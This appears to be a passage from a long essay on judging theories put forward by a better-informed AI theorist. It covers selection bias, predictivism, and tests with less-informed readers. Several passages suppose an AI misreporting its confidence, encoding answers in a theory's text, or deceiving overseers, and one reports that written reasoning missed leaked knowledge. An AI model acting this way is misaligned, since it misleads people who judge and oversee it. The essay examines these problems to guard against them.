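Scientists who run trials often know something in advance about how the treatment will do in different places. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, model a researcher who can test a treatment in either Milan or Copenhagen and wants an evaluator to approve it. Degan, Li and Xie (2019) used a simpler version in an experiment whose title they took from that paper. The treatment has an even chance of working at each of two sites, independently of the other. Its overall value is the average of the two, so it is worth 1 if it works at both sites, 1/2 if it works at one, and 0 if it works at neither. The researcher runs a trial at one site, and the evaluator sees the result but not which site it came from.

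If the researcher picks the site at random, the trial has a 1/2 chance of a good result. A good result means the treatment works at that site and has an even chance of working at the other, so its expected value is 3/4. After a bad result, its expected value is 1/4.

Now suppose the researcher privately learns whether the treatment works at one of the sites. If it does, the researcher runs the trial there, and if it doesn't, at the other site. The trial will now give a good result unless the treatment fails at both sites, so the chance of a good result rises to 3/4. After a good result, three possibilities are equally likely: the treatment works at both sites, only at the first, or only at the second. The expected value is the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which is 2/3. A bad result now proves that the treatment works at neither site.

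| | Site chosen at random | Site chosen with private knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Expected value after a good result | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Expected value after a bad result | 1/4 | 0 |

The expected value before the trial is 1/2 in both columns, as the equation at the start requires. Informed selection makes good news more common and less informative, and bad news rarer and more informative. A judge who suspects a theorist of offering safe predictions should likewise give less credit for successes and treat a failure as worse than usual.

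Whether informed selection helps the evaluator depends on the cost of approval. The evaluator should approve a treatment when its expected value exceeds that cost. If the cost is 0.1 and the site is chosen at random, the evaluator should approve whatever the result, and gains 0.4 on average. With informed selection, the evaluator can reject the treatments that work nowhere, which raises the average gain to 0.425. If the cost is 0.7 and the site is chosen at random, the evaluator gains 0.025 on average by approving only after a good result. Informed selection removes this gain, because a good result then implies an expected value of only 2/3. An evaluator who ignored the selection and still approved after a good result would lose 0.025 on average.

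Di Tillio and colleagues show that the evaluator gains from this kind of selection when the cost is below 1/2 and loses, or at best breaks even, when it is higher. When the cost is between 2/3 and 3/4, the researcher also loses, because a sensible evaluator rejects everything, which they call a credibility crisis. Both would be better off if the researcher could promise not to look at the sites in advance, but once the evaluator trusts that promise, the researcher has a reason to break it. Judges of theories often resemble an evaluator who faces a high cost, since few people accept a surprising theory without strong evidence.

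Site selection also happens in real trials. Degan and colleagues cite Hunt Allcott's study of trials of the energy company Opower's conservation programme. The first 10 sites, which the company chose, showed effects well above the average at the next 101. Those trials were large, but a large sample at favourable sites provides little evidence about effects at unfavourable ones.

In *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018), the same three economists, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, later studied more generally when selected evidence is more informative than random evidence. In their model, a researcher makes more observations than the evaluator will see and reports only the most favourable ones. Each observation is the truth plus random noise. If the noise follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, an evaluator who knows how many observations the researcher made is better off with the selected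 ones than with the same number chosen at random. The highest of many normal draws varies less than a single draw, so an evaluator who allows for the expected exaggeration can estimate the truth more precisely. With exponential noise, in which extreme values are more common, the highest draw varies more and the evaluator is worse off.

The evaluator in this model must know how many observations the researcher made. Uncertainty about that number tends to hurt the evaluator, though selected evidence can still be better than random evidence. For the ecologist, the corresponding number is how many consequences the AI passed over.

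### The Montreal experiment

Degan and colleagues tested the two-site model with paid volunteers in Montreal. Two bins stood in for the sites. Each held 50 balls of one colour, which was equally likely to be red or blue. A project was worth one point for every red ball in the two bins. The researcher chose a bin, the computer showed both players its colour, and the evaluator decided whether to carry out the project. An evaluator who did so gave up an endowment of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher was paid only if the evaluator went ahead.

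Eighteen pairs of researchers and evaluators played 30 rounds in which the researcher chose blindly, and then 30 in which the researcher first saw the colour of one bin. Another 18 evaluators played with a computer in the researcher's role that always followed the selective strategy, so these evaluators had no reason to wonder how a human partner might behave.

The human researchers followed the selective strategy 83.9 per cent of the time, and a third of them always followed it. The evaluators adjusted much less than the theory requires. After a red ball, the project is worth 75 points on average if the researcher chose blindly and about 67 if the researcher selected, so at a cost of 70 points evaluators should always accept in the first case and never in the second. They accepted 51.0 per cent of the time in the first case and 46.1 per cent in the second, a difference that could easily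 be due to chance. With the computer as researcher, acceptance fell from 65.4 to 46.3 per cent, which was statistically significant but still much smaller than the predicted fall from 100 per cent to zero.

These figures are weaker evidence of gullibility than they look. Human researchers did not always select, so by Degan and colleagues' formula, a red ball in their rounds implied an average value of about 68.7 points. An evaluator who wrongly accepted gave up 70 points for an average of 68.7, a loss worth 13 Canadian cents. When the researcher chose blindly, evaluators also rejected about half the projects they should have accepted, so many of them may have found the two options too close to choose between.

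Their response to bad news from the computer is more revealing. When the computer selected, a blue ball proved that both bins were blue and the project was worth nothing. At a cost of 10 points, 37.3 per cent of decisions were still to go ahead, against 87.5 per cent when the choice of bin was blind. Most evaluators, then, understood that selection had changed what a bad result meant, but a large minority paid 10 points for a worthless project. (With human researchers the figure was 43.1 per cent, but there it was not clearly a mistake. They departed from the selective strategy often enough that a blue ball still left an average value of about 12 points.)

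Selection helped the researchers. At a cost of 70 points, their expected earnings rose from about 29 to 34 points, although theory predicts a fall because evaluators should stop accepting anything. The evaluators' earnings moved as the theory predicts, rising at the two lower costs and falling at the highest, from 69.9 to 68.4 points. They would have earned 70 by refusing every project.

The rounds with selection always came second, so practice or fatigue could account for part of the change.

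### Selection neglect

Selection neglect means treating selected evidence as if it were a random sample. The Montreal evaluators had to work out both what the researcher would do and what that implied. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed the first difficulty by having a computer select the evidence and telling people the rule it used.

Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Before starting, participants had to show that they understood this rule by answering questions about it.

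In one task, most people saw 150 first, guessed that the average was high, and then saw 110, 150 and 110. Two other numbers were missing. They had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers would give 130. The 74 people in this condition answered 119.4 on average. A control group of 38, who also saw a 70 in place of each missing number, averaged 109.8.

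On a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the answer that ignores the missing numbers, selection raised people's errors by an average of 0.4 to 0.6 across the eight tasks. But in the main condition and two variants of it, 60 per cent of participants, and 87 per cent of those who answered consistently, most often gave answers at one end of the scale or the other. People who noticed that numbers were missing mostly corrected for this fully, and the rest did not correct for it at all.

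Further tests suggest that many participants did not think of the missing numbers. When asked directly for the average of numbers that were all below 100, or all above it, almost 80 per cent knew the answer. A hint to pay attention to the numbers they had not seen cut the neglect by about half. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased the neglect, even though the missing ones were just as easy to work out. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no detectable difference. Jin, Luca and Martin found that feedback helped, but their players got it repeatedly in a game about a single withheld number.

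Enke told participants the rule, whereas a judge listening to a better-informed theorist seldom knows it. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much people knew. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed the participant every red one, but each blue one with only a 10 per cent chance. The participant then guessed how many red balls the urn held. There were 62 people in each of three groups, and the groups differed only in what the instructions said about the selection:

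| What participants knew | How often they guessed 60 red balls (correct rate: 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That they would not see some of the draws | 53.1% |
| Nothing about any selection | 56.6% |

People who knew the exact rule showed no sign of neglect. This seems to conflict with Enke's result, but choosing one of three urns is easier than calculating an average, and Enke found that neglect grows with the difficulty of the calculation. The comparison between the other two groups matters more for judges, and it showed that a warning that some draws were missing made almost no difference.

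The warning did not make people less confident either. The three groups were about equally confident, and all grew more confident as the rounds went on. Yet people in the two less informed groups often saw samples that were almost entirely red, although they knew that no urn was more than 60 per cent red. Statistical training did not help. Those who did best on a test of careful reasoning were, if anything, more likely to draw the conclusion that would have been right for a random sample. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people may well suspect a bias but find it simpler to ignore it when they don't know its form.

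An ecologist who knows that theorists favour their own theories is much like the group that received the warning. The ecologist knows that the AI may have left something out, but not how many consequences it considered or how it chose among them. If these results apply here, general distrust of the AI will not lead the ecologist to discount its predictions by the right amount.

### From coloured balls to theories

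Laboratory games have an advantage over studies of real scientific judgement because the experimenter knows the right answer, so we can tell that Enke's participants were wrong when they said 119 instead of 110. If two scientists disagree about how far a successful prediction supports a theory, it may take decades to find out which of them was wrong, if anyone ever does. The games also make the judge's task much easier, because there are only a few possibilities, their starting probabilities are known, and nobody can lie about a result. Many people neglect selection even then, which is a good reason to expect some neglect among people who judge theories. Enke thinks that correcting for selection is probably much harder outside the laboratory.

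We can't infer the size of the effect among scientists from these games, though. Enke's participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each task, but a scientist can spend months evaluating a theory, question the theorist and consult colleagues who know the field. Scientists also have more at stake than a few euros. On the other hand, the selection in these games was mild. In the two-site model it lowers the value implied by a good result only from 3/4 to 2/3, whereas in the sardine example it lowered the Bayes factor from 1,000 to 1.3. Correcting only halfway for selection would do little harm in the two-site model but could badly mislead a judge in the sardine example.

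The games also contain no theories. A theorist's successes usually come with a story that connects them, but nothing in the games explains why a ball is red. A good story might distract a judge from what is missing, or it might help the judge see what else ought to be true. These experiments don't show which happens, or how people treat an AI theorist, whom some judges may trust too much and others dismiss. Too much suspicion is also an error, and the Montreal evaluators made it when they turned down good projects even though no selection had taken place.

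Enke's hint worked as well as it did partly because the missing numbers were easy to fill in. Once participants thought about one, they knew it was below 100 and could put in 70. An ecologist who took the same advice would have to work out what the sunspot theory implies for ports the AI never mentioned, then find out what happened there.

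## Whether success belongs to the theory or to the theorist's knowledge

Suppose the ecologist does this for all 40 ports, so that the AI no longer chooses which results to show. Suppose also that the sunspot theory is now looser, so that a peak in sunspot activity makes sardine catches collapse some years later "where local conditions allow". The AI works out what the theory implies for each port and is right about 38 of them. The ecologist could not have done the same, because the theory doesn't specify which local conditions matter. The AI decides that using what it knows about currents, wars and overfishing. Its record shows that it knows a great deal about sardine catches, but the theory's claim about sunspots may have contributed nothing to its predictions.

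Several philosophers and economists have argued that successful predictions support a theory because they show that the theorist is reliable. Each argument needs a premise connecting the theorist's reliability to the theory's truth. That premise can fail when the theorist predicts from one body of knowledge and states a theory about something else.

### Ninety-nine correct calls

The philosopher Patrick Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, compares two people. One watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reads back the results, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. The other predicts all 100 tosses in advance, including heads on the last, and gets the first 99 right. The people Maher asked gave heads on the 100th toss a probability of about one half in the first case and nearly one in the second. They thought the first person was probably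 guessing, while the second must have some reliable way of predicting the tosses.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a judge starts with odds of a million to one against the second person having a perfect method, and assumes that anyone without such a method is right half the time. Each correct call then doubles the odds in favour of a perfect method. After 20 correct calls the odds are about even, after 30 they are about a thousand to one in favour, and by the 99th the remaining doubt is negligible.

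Maher turns this into a general argument for predictivism. He defines the reliability of a method as the probability that a hypothesis is true, given that the method generated it. In the simplest version of the argument, a method is either completely reliable or no better than chance. Let r be the probability, after the evidence is in, that the method is reliable, and let d be the probability that the hypothesis is true if the method is no better than chance. Then:

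P(hypothesis) = r × 1 + (1 − r) × d

Maher proves, on assumptions he thinks normal science usually meets, that r is higher if the method predicted the evidence than if someone fed the evidence into it. Since d is the same in both cases, the hypothesis is more probable after a prediction. If d is 0.01, for example, increasing r from 0.05 to 0.9 raises the probability of the hypothesis from about 6 per cent to about 90 per cent.

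The premise that connects the theorist to the theory is the 1 in this equation. It follows from Maher's definition, on which a reliable method is one that generates true hypotheses. With coins this is harmless, because the hypothesis is just the list of calls, and anyone who is good at calling tosses is good at producing such lists. But the sunspot theory is not a list of catches. If the AI's skill at predicting catches has no bearing on whether its theories are true, the 1 becomes another d:

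P(theory) = r × d + (1 − r) × d = d

However reliable the AI proves to be, the theory is no more credible than it was at the start. But if the two skills partly overlap, part of the credit belongs to the theory.

The coin caller might also have a theory that the tosses follow the movements of Jupiter, from which he calculates each one. The judge gives this theory a probability of one in a million. He gives a probability of one in a thousand to the theory being false but the caller having another source, such as a friend who controls the coin with a hidden magnet. Otherwise the caller is guessing. After 99 correct calls, the probability that he is guessing is negligible, and the judge should be about 99.9 per cent sure of the other source and give the Jupiter theory about 0.1 per cent.

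The Bayes factor for the Jupiter theory is about 1,000, and a thousand more correct predictions would not raise it, because the magnet explains them as well as Jupiter does. The maximum is 1 divided by the probability that the theorist has another source for the predictions if the theory is false. An AI that has read the catch records almost certainly has another source, so the maximum in its case is close to 1.

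Maher's scientific example is Mendeleev, whose 1871 table contained 62 known elements and who described three undiscovered ones. After chemists discovered the first of the three, they became much more confident about the other two. Maher argues that adding one element to 62 cannot explain this, so the chemists must have taken the success as a sign that looking for patterns among the elements was a better method than they had supposed. The method had met with ridicule in 1866, when John Newlands presented an earlier pattern to the Chemical Society and someone asked whether he had tried alphabetical order. The connecting premise is much safer in Mendeleev's case because he had no private source of information about undiscovered elements. His predictions came from the table, and other chemists could see its gaps for themselves.

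Marc Lange's variation on the coin example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, shows why that matters. Suppose the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We would then trust the person who watched them about as much as the person who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. When the sequence looks random, Lange argues, successful prediction makes us suspect that there is "something we have not noticed that ties the sequence together". The AI's 38 successes should make the ecologist suspect the same about the ports, but ocean currents could be what ties them together.

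John Worrall also finds Lange's example instructive. According to Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz (2014), in *Introduction*, he takes it to show that what matters is whether support spreads from one part of a theory to the rest, regardless of whether the theory or the evidence came first. The AI's successes at 38 ports support its prediction for a 41st, but they need not support the claim that sunspots are involved.

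### White's archer

Roger White compares the theorist to an archer whose target is the truth. He considers two possible explanations for why she chose a theory that entails the evidence. She may have designed it to do so, or her choice may have been reliably aimed at the truth, which means roughly that the way she arrived at the theory gave her a good chance of finding a true one. The theory's success is evidence of good aim if she did not design it to fit, but if she did, we learn nothing about her aim because the design already explains the fit.

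White's argument needs the premise that, once we rule out design, good aim is the likely explanation. This premise fails under selective offering. If an AI fixed its theory before reading any records and then mentioned three successes out of 40, those successes came from neither design nor good aim. The premise also fails for the looser sunspot theory, but for a different reason, which is that the theory does not entail the results at all. It seems to entail them only because the AI adds its own knowledge when it works out what the theory implies for each port.

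The judge can see whether a theory's predictions match the observable results, but not whether its explanation is true. Correct predictions are good evidence that the theorist can find true explanations if the theorist uses the same method for both. But a theorist who already knows the results can also get every prediction right by building those results into the theory, and the judge may not be able to tell the difference.

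### Endorsement

Eric Barnes thinks we should ask on what basis someone endorses a theory, and that it is a mistake to ask how the theorist built it. A scientist endorses a theory by publicly giving it a probability at least as high as the judge's, and high enough that later successes would add to the scientist's credibility. A result is endorsement-novel if the scientist's endorsement did not rest on observational evidence for that result.

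On Barnes's account, when a credible scientist endorses a theory without having seen the evidence, the judge can infer that the scientist has some reason for believing it, even if the judge does not know what the reason is. If the prediction then succeeds, the success supports that reason and so, indirectly, the theory. Barnes writes that the success is evidence for the credibility of the endorser and, more specifically, of the endorser's background beliefs, but that "novel success is not direct evidence of theory truth" (quoted in Magnus 2011, *Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes' Predictivism*).

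A successful prediction helps the theory in this way only if the background beliefs it supports are the ones that led the scientist to endorse the theory. Suppose the AI endorses the sunspot theory because of an old correlation between solar activity and plankton, but predicts catches from what it knows about currents and fishing fleets. Its successes support its beliefs about currents and fleets, which are no reason to believe the sunspot theory. Yet these results are all endorsement-novel, because the AI endorsed the theory only on the basis of the plankton correlation. Barnes's condition, like use-novelty, can therefore hold for a result that the theorist fully expected on other grounds.

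A reviewer of Barnes's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* also objects to the first step. An endorser may have no hidden reason and may just have started out more inclined than the judge to believe the theory. The reviewer adds that scientists have often endorsed theories on what looks, in retrospect, like insufficient evidence, but finds the second step much more convincing.

Barnes also distinguishes virtuous from unvirtuous endorsers. A virtuous endorser states a probability that fits their own evidence and background beliefs, while an unvirtuous one does not, perhaps because colleagues expect them to support the theory whatever its merits. Judges often cannot tell which kind they are dealing with, and Barnes thinks one way they protect themselves is by preferring predictions to accommodations. Someone who backs a weak theory under pressure can always point to evidence it already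 fits, but has no particular reason to expect its new predictions to succeed.

A better-informed theorist can evade this protection. Suppose the AI's evidence gives the sunspot theory a probability of 5 per cent, but the AI tells the ecologist 90 per cent and then uses its knowledge of currents to make 38 correct predictions. It would be an unvirtuous endorser with an excellent record, but the same problem would arise with a virtuous one. If the plankton data did justify 90 per cent, the 38 successes would still come from the AI's knowledge of currents and would still give the ecologist no evidence about sunspots. Virtue in Barnes's sense makes the stated probability worth taking into account, but the judge still has to find out where the predictions came from.

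### Going first as a signal of ability

Economists have approached the question through researchers' incentives. Kahn, Landsburg and Stockman (1996), in *The Positive Economics of Methodology*, examine predictivism with a model in which researchers choose strategies and respond to rewards. Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, credits both them and Maher with the insight that, if some theories come from better sources than others, making theorists announce their ideas before they see the data screens out the worse sources, which could otherwise go undetected because their theories fit the data.

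The order in which researchers work can signal their ability. In an invented example, half of all researchers are able. If they theorize before seeing the data, an able researcher's theory survives its test 80 per cent of the time and a less able researcher's 20 per cent. A judge who sees a theory survive such a test should therefore raise the probability that the researcher is able from 50 to 80 per cent. If researchers look at the data first, everyone can produce a theory that fits, so a good fit leaves that probability at 50 per cent.

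If researchers know how able they are and can choose whether to theorize before or after looking at the data, a judge can learn something about their ability from that choice before the result comes in. Suppose a theory fitted to known data earns 50, a theory that survives a test earns 100, and one that fails earns nothing. An able researcher who expects 80 from theorizing first will do so, while a less able one who expects 20 will look at the data first.

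An AI that privately holds the data can expect the full 100, however good or bad it is at finding true theories, so it will always choose to go first and will always succeed. The signal works only if predictions succeed because the theorist is good at finding true theories, and here they succeed because the AI already has the data.

Chen disputes the conclusion that it is best to theorize before looking at the data. When theorists look first, fewer bad theories are weeded out, but the theorists can also improve their ideas, and Chen shows that this improvement can outweigh the weaker screening. He also reports an earlier comparison of stock-trading strategies from peer-reviewed papers with strategies found by mechanically searching the data. The peer-reviewed strategies did no better after publication, which Chen takes to mean that good sources of theory are rare in that field.

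Chen's argument assumes that people mainly want an idea that works, such as a profitable investment strategy. In his model, a theory is text or mathematics that explains why the recommended idea is good, and its exact content doesn't matter. He notes that anyone can add text to a strategy found by searching the data and call it a theory. An investor may not mind, as long as the strategy makes money. But the ecologist wants to know whether sunspots affect sardines, and anyone who has to manage a fishery without the AI needs a theory that works without it.

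### What a novice can check

A judge who cannot follow a theorist's reasoning may still be able to check the theorist's record. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explains how in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He calls a statement esoteric if a novice has no way of telling whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can tell. A statement can change from one to the other, as in Goldman's example that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in the street in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see for themselves. If someone repeatedly makes esoteric statements that novices later find to be true, the novices can infer that this person has some special way of knowing.

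Goldman argues that luck is seldom a plausible alternative explanation for experts' success, because many of the questions they answer have a vast number of possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find one workable series of steps among indefinitely many.

On Goldman's account, the novice can infer that the expert has a special fund of information and some method of using it, but presumably will not know exactly what these are. The check therefore shows that the theorist has a way of getting right answers to questions of a certain kind, but not that the theorist's explanation of the method is correct. By Goldman's reasoning, the islanders in Jamaica should have concluded, correctly, that Columbus had a special way of knowing about eclipses. Their mistake was to accept his explanation of how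 he knew.

The same is true of Goldman's example of a novice watching someone repair an air-conditioning system. The novice can see that the repair worked, but the repairer may have been wrong about what caused the fault. Some statements never become exoteric. The ecologist can look up whether catches collapsed at a port, but she will never be able to observe directly whether sunspots were responsible.

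A theorist's good record gives a theory some support. Goldman thinks a novice can infer from a person's superior expertise that the person's conclusions are more likely to be true. If the AI has predicted sardine catches well and sincerely believes the sunspot theory, its belief is some evidence for the theory. But the ecologist would have had just as much reason to believe any other theory of sardine catches that the AI had sincerely put forward. The support comes from the AI's testimony, and it is only as good as the AI's sincerity and its expertise in explaining catches as well as predicting them.

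That last condition is hard to check. Magnus points out that we trust experts only within limits. We believe an elderly physicist less readily about vitamins than about physics. Other limits are harder for an outsider to see. An expert on viral infections has less authority on bacterial ones, but we cannot directly observe the difference between the two. Magnus concludes that we need some background theory of our own to see where a person's expertise ends. An AI that has learned from a huge number of records could be excellent at predicting catches and poor at explaining them, even though the two look like a single subject.

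### Giving the theory to someone who knows less

When the theorist makes the predictions, it is hard to tell whether their success comes from the theory or from the theorist's knowledge. To separate the two, the judge can fix the text of the theory and give it to a reader who lacks that knowledge, either a person or a weaker AI model. The reader answers new questions, and the judge compares the answers with those of similar readers who have not seen the text. Any improvement must come from something in the text, since the reader received nothing else.

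Suppose the judge asks 20 questions about ports and years that nobody has yet discussed, and that catches collapsed in half of them. A reader without the theory gets 10 right, the same as guessing, while a reader with it gets 18. The AI gets 19 with or without the theory in front of it.

| | Correct without the theory | Correct with the theory |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 19 | 19 |
| Reader, if the theory is informative | 10 | 18 |
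| Reader, if the theory is empty | 10 | 11 |

The AI's own scores don't help us judge the theory, because the AI already knows nearly all the answers and would score the same whether the theory were excellent or worthless. The reader's score does distinguish these cases. If the reader gets 18 out of 20, they have almost certainly learned something from the text, since someone guessing would do at least that well only about once in 5,000 attempts. If the reader gets 11, they have probably learned nothing from it, since guessing does at least that well about 41 per cent of the time. The AI's 19 would then reflect knowledge that it had not put into the theory.

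The looser sunspot theory would probably fail this test. A reader who learns that catches collapse "where local conditions allow" still can't tell which ports to choose. For the theory to pass, the AI would have to write down which conditions matter and how. Those conditions might then predict the collapses just as well without the sunspots.

Asking people how good a theory seems is no substitute for having them answer questions with it. In the study by Li and colleagues, a language model rated AI theories with more causal paths higher, although those theories predicted the data no better. A reader who has to answer questions with such a theory will soon find out whether the extra paths help.

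A theory can pass the test and still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, among the false theories that critics of scientific realism credit with impressive novel predictions. A reader with Ptolemy's text could have done well on questions about the planets. The test would correctly have shown that the text was informative, whoever wrote it, but not whether its account of the heavens was right.

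### Answers hidden in the text

The reader can also improve because the text contains the answers, regardless of the theory. The answers to 20 yes-or-no questions amount to 20 bits of information, and three ordinary characters of computer text can store 24. The AI could include the answers without using a secret code or intending to reveal them. It might add that the effect of sunspots is weaker in sheltered bays, stronger where fleets converted to steam before 1910, and absent near the mouths of large rivers. Each of these qualifications could look like part of the theory but actually record what happened at one or two ports, which is another form of hidden accommodation.

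One remedy is to choose the questions after the text is fixed, so that the AI cannot write the text to suit them. This works only if there are many more possible questions than the text could answer individually. If every question must be about one of the same 40 collapses, the AI can encode all the answers in 40 bits, or five characters, and it makes no difference which 20 the judge picks.

Another remedy is to penalize length. A judge can do this by measuring the text and the reader's improvement in the same unit. Suppose the reader without the theory gives each answer a probability of one half. That reader needs one more bit of information per question to be certain of the answers, or 20 bits in all. The reader with the theory gives a probability of 0.9 to each answer they choose, and is right 18 times and wrong twice. The information still missing is:

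−18 × log₂(0.9) − 2 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 2.7 + 6.6 ≈ 9.4 bits

The theory has saved the reader about 10.6 bits, or 0.53 bits per question. If its text takes up 1,000 bits after compression, the theory must help at that rate for about 1,900 questions to save that many. A list of answers never saves more bits than it takes up, because each answer takes one bit to write down and saves at most one bit.

No readable theory could pass on these terms with only 20 questions, so a judge with few questions must rely on choosing them late. A length penalty also favours simple theories, even though the truth about sardines may be complicated.

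Neither remedy deals with a text that combines useful facts with a theory that doesn't help anyone predict. If Columbus had given the islanders his almanac along with his account of God's anger, they could have predicted every remaining eclipse in its tables, but those predictions would have come entirely from the almanac. The judge can check for this by giving other readers the same text with the theory removed. If readers who learn about the bays, the steamships and the rivers, but not about the sunspots, get 17 out of 20, then the sunspot theory accounts for at most one of the 18 correct answers.

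### Two earlier versions of the test

Researchers who study AI explanations have worked on a closely related problem. A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs, and an explanation's quality can be measured by how much it improves those predictions. Hase, Zhang and colleagues noticed in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) that an explanation can also help by giving the output away. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The model's explanation was that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", and one of the choices was "exhaustion".

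Their measure takes account of this in three steps. First, the observer predicts the model's answer twice, once from the question alone and once from the question and the explanation together. The difference in accuracy is the explanation's effect. Next, the observer tries to predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. If this succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. Finally, Hase and colleagues calculate the average effect separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and take the midpoint of the two averages:

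score = ½ × (average effect when leaking + average effect when not leaking)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and improve accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, while the other 10 do not leak and do not improve accuracy. The simple average is 27 points, but the adjusted score is 15 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

Hase and colleagues used a language model as the observer and checked this choice in two experiments with people. They estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85 per cent of the time in one set of commonsense questions, and about 97 per cent in a set of questions about how two sentences are logically related. They do not regard leaking as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. They also trained models to write explanations that helped the observer, with a penalty for merely restating the answer,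 and this improved the scores in some settings.

One of their results is a reason for caution when using such a test on theories. Models that wrote an explanation with a particular answer already in view scored higher than models that wrote one from the question alone. An explanation can therefore be very helpful to an observer even if it played no part in producing the answer.

This measure differs from the test for theories in two ways. First, Hase and colleagues asked how well an observer could predict the model's answer, right or wrong, whereas the ecologist wants to predict what happened to the sardines. Second, each of their explanations was about the same question the observer had to answer, which is why leaking was so common, but a theory has to help with questions its author has not seen.

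A proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano is closer to the test in both respects. Beth Barnes explained a simplified version in 2021, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. Barnes starts from the problem of supervising an AI that knows more than its overseers and could easily deceive them with plans that look good but have seriously bad consequences. Training the AI to answer questions honestly does not obviously solve this, because people can train it only on questions they can answer themselves.

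Christiano proposes having an AI search for a text that helps people make predictions. A text scores well if people who read it predict known results accurately and also find it plausible in its own right. People then use the best text to answer questions to which nobody knows the answer. Like a length penalty, the plausibility requirement discourages long lists of arbitrary exceptions, which most readers would think unlikely to be true. Because people make the predictions from the text, it has to contain what they need. If an AI made the predictions itself and attached a plausible explanation to each, nothing would force the explanations to match its actual reasoning.

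Barnes presents this as a research proposal with serious open questions. A text containing everything a powerful AI knows might be far too large for anyone to read, and its parts might be hard to judge separately because they depend on one another. The reader test has a smaller version of the same problem. If a reader does no better with a theory than without it, the theory may be empty, or the reader may not know how to use it. Most people given the equations of general relativity would predict Mercury's orbit no better than before. The best reader for the sunspot theory would be a fisheries scientist who can handle the mathematics but has never seen the records from those ports.

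## Asking the AI what it expected without the theory

A test with less informed readers shows whether a theory's text helps anyone predict, but not how much risk the AI took with the predictions it offered. To measure that risk, the judge needs the AI's theory-free forecast, because the expectations of a better-informed theorist set the denominator of the Bayes factor. If the judge can get that forecast, each result earns the theory credit by this rule:

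credit = log₂(probability the theory gave the result) − log₂(the AI's theory-free forecast of it)

This is the Bayes factor on a logarithmic scale. Each bit of credit doubles the odds on the theory, and the judge can add up the credit from several results as long as each forecast takes account of the results before it. If the theory makes a collapse in sardine catches certain, the first term is zero. The ecologist would have given the collapse a probability of 0.1, and so would award the theory 3.3 bits. If the AI's forecast without the theory was 0.95, the theory gets 0.07 bits under the rule.

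The rule also subtracts credit for failed predictions. Suppose the theory gives each collapse a probability of 0.98 and the AI would give it 0.95 without the theory. The theory then gains about 0.04 bits for each collapse. If catches hold up instead, the theory loses about 1.3 bits, because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.02 and the AI gave it 0.05. If the theory is false and the AI is calibrated, the theory loses about 0.02 bits per prediction on average. If the ecologist's 0.1 replaced the AI's 0.95, the same false theory would gain about 2.9 bits per prediction. A theory gains credit on average only if it forecasts better than the AI does without it.

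### How much a stated probability reveals

The easiest way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask for a number, but that number may have no connection to how the model behaves elsewhere. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for such a connection in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. They gave the models 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in each area, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred the single degree of belief that best explained a model's answers. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers. For weak models, it was much less predictive.

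Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found that models' decisions reflect some information that their stated probabilities leave out. They asked four models how likely a patient was to have a condition, and asked separately whether the model would diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information, the decision would not improve predictions of which patients were ill. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, it did improve them, reducing prediction error by about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout but only 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The stated probabilities were also often inconsistent. A model's probability for a patient could differ from the weighted average of the probabilities it gave when told each possible value of one more fact about that patient.

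A capable model that is trying to answer honestly will usually give a fair summary of what it expects. But its expectations may already depend on the theory, and telling it to set the theory aside may not work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested a similar instruction on nine models with 477 forecasting questions. They told the models to use only what people knew before January 2023. Some questions concerned events the models had probably seen in training, and others concerned events after their training data ended. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both kinds about equally well, but it removed only 48 per cent of the gap in performance between them.

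The later events might simply have been harder to predict, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data stop in September 2024, had an average squared error of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data run to about the end of that year, had an error of 0.136, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that neither had seen. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the leak, because models trained to reason at length openly broke the date limit in only 1.2 per cent of their written reasoning, even though they showed larger gaps than the others.

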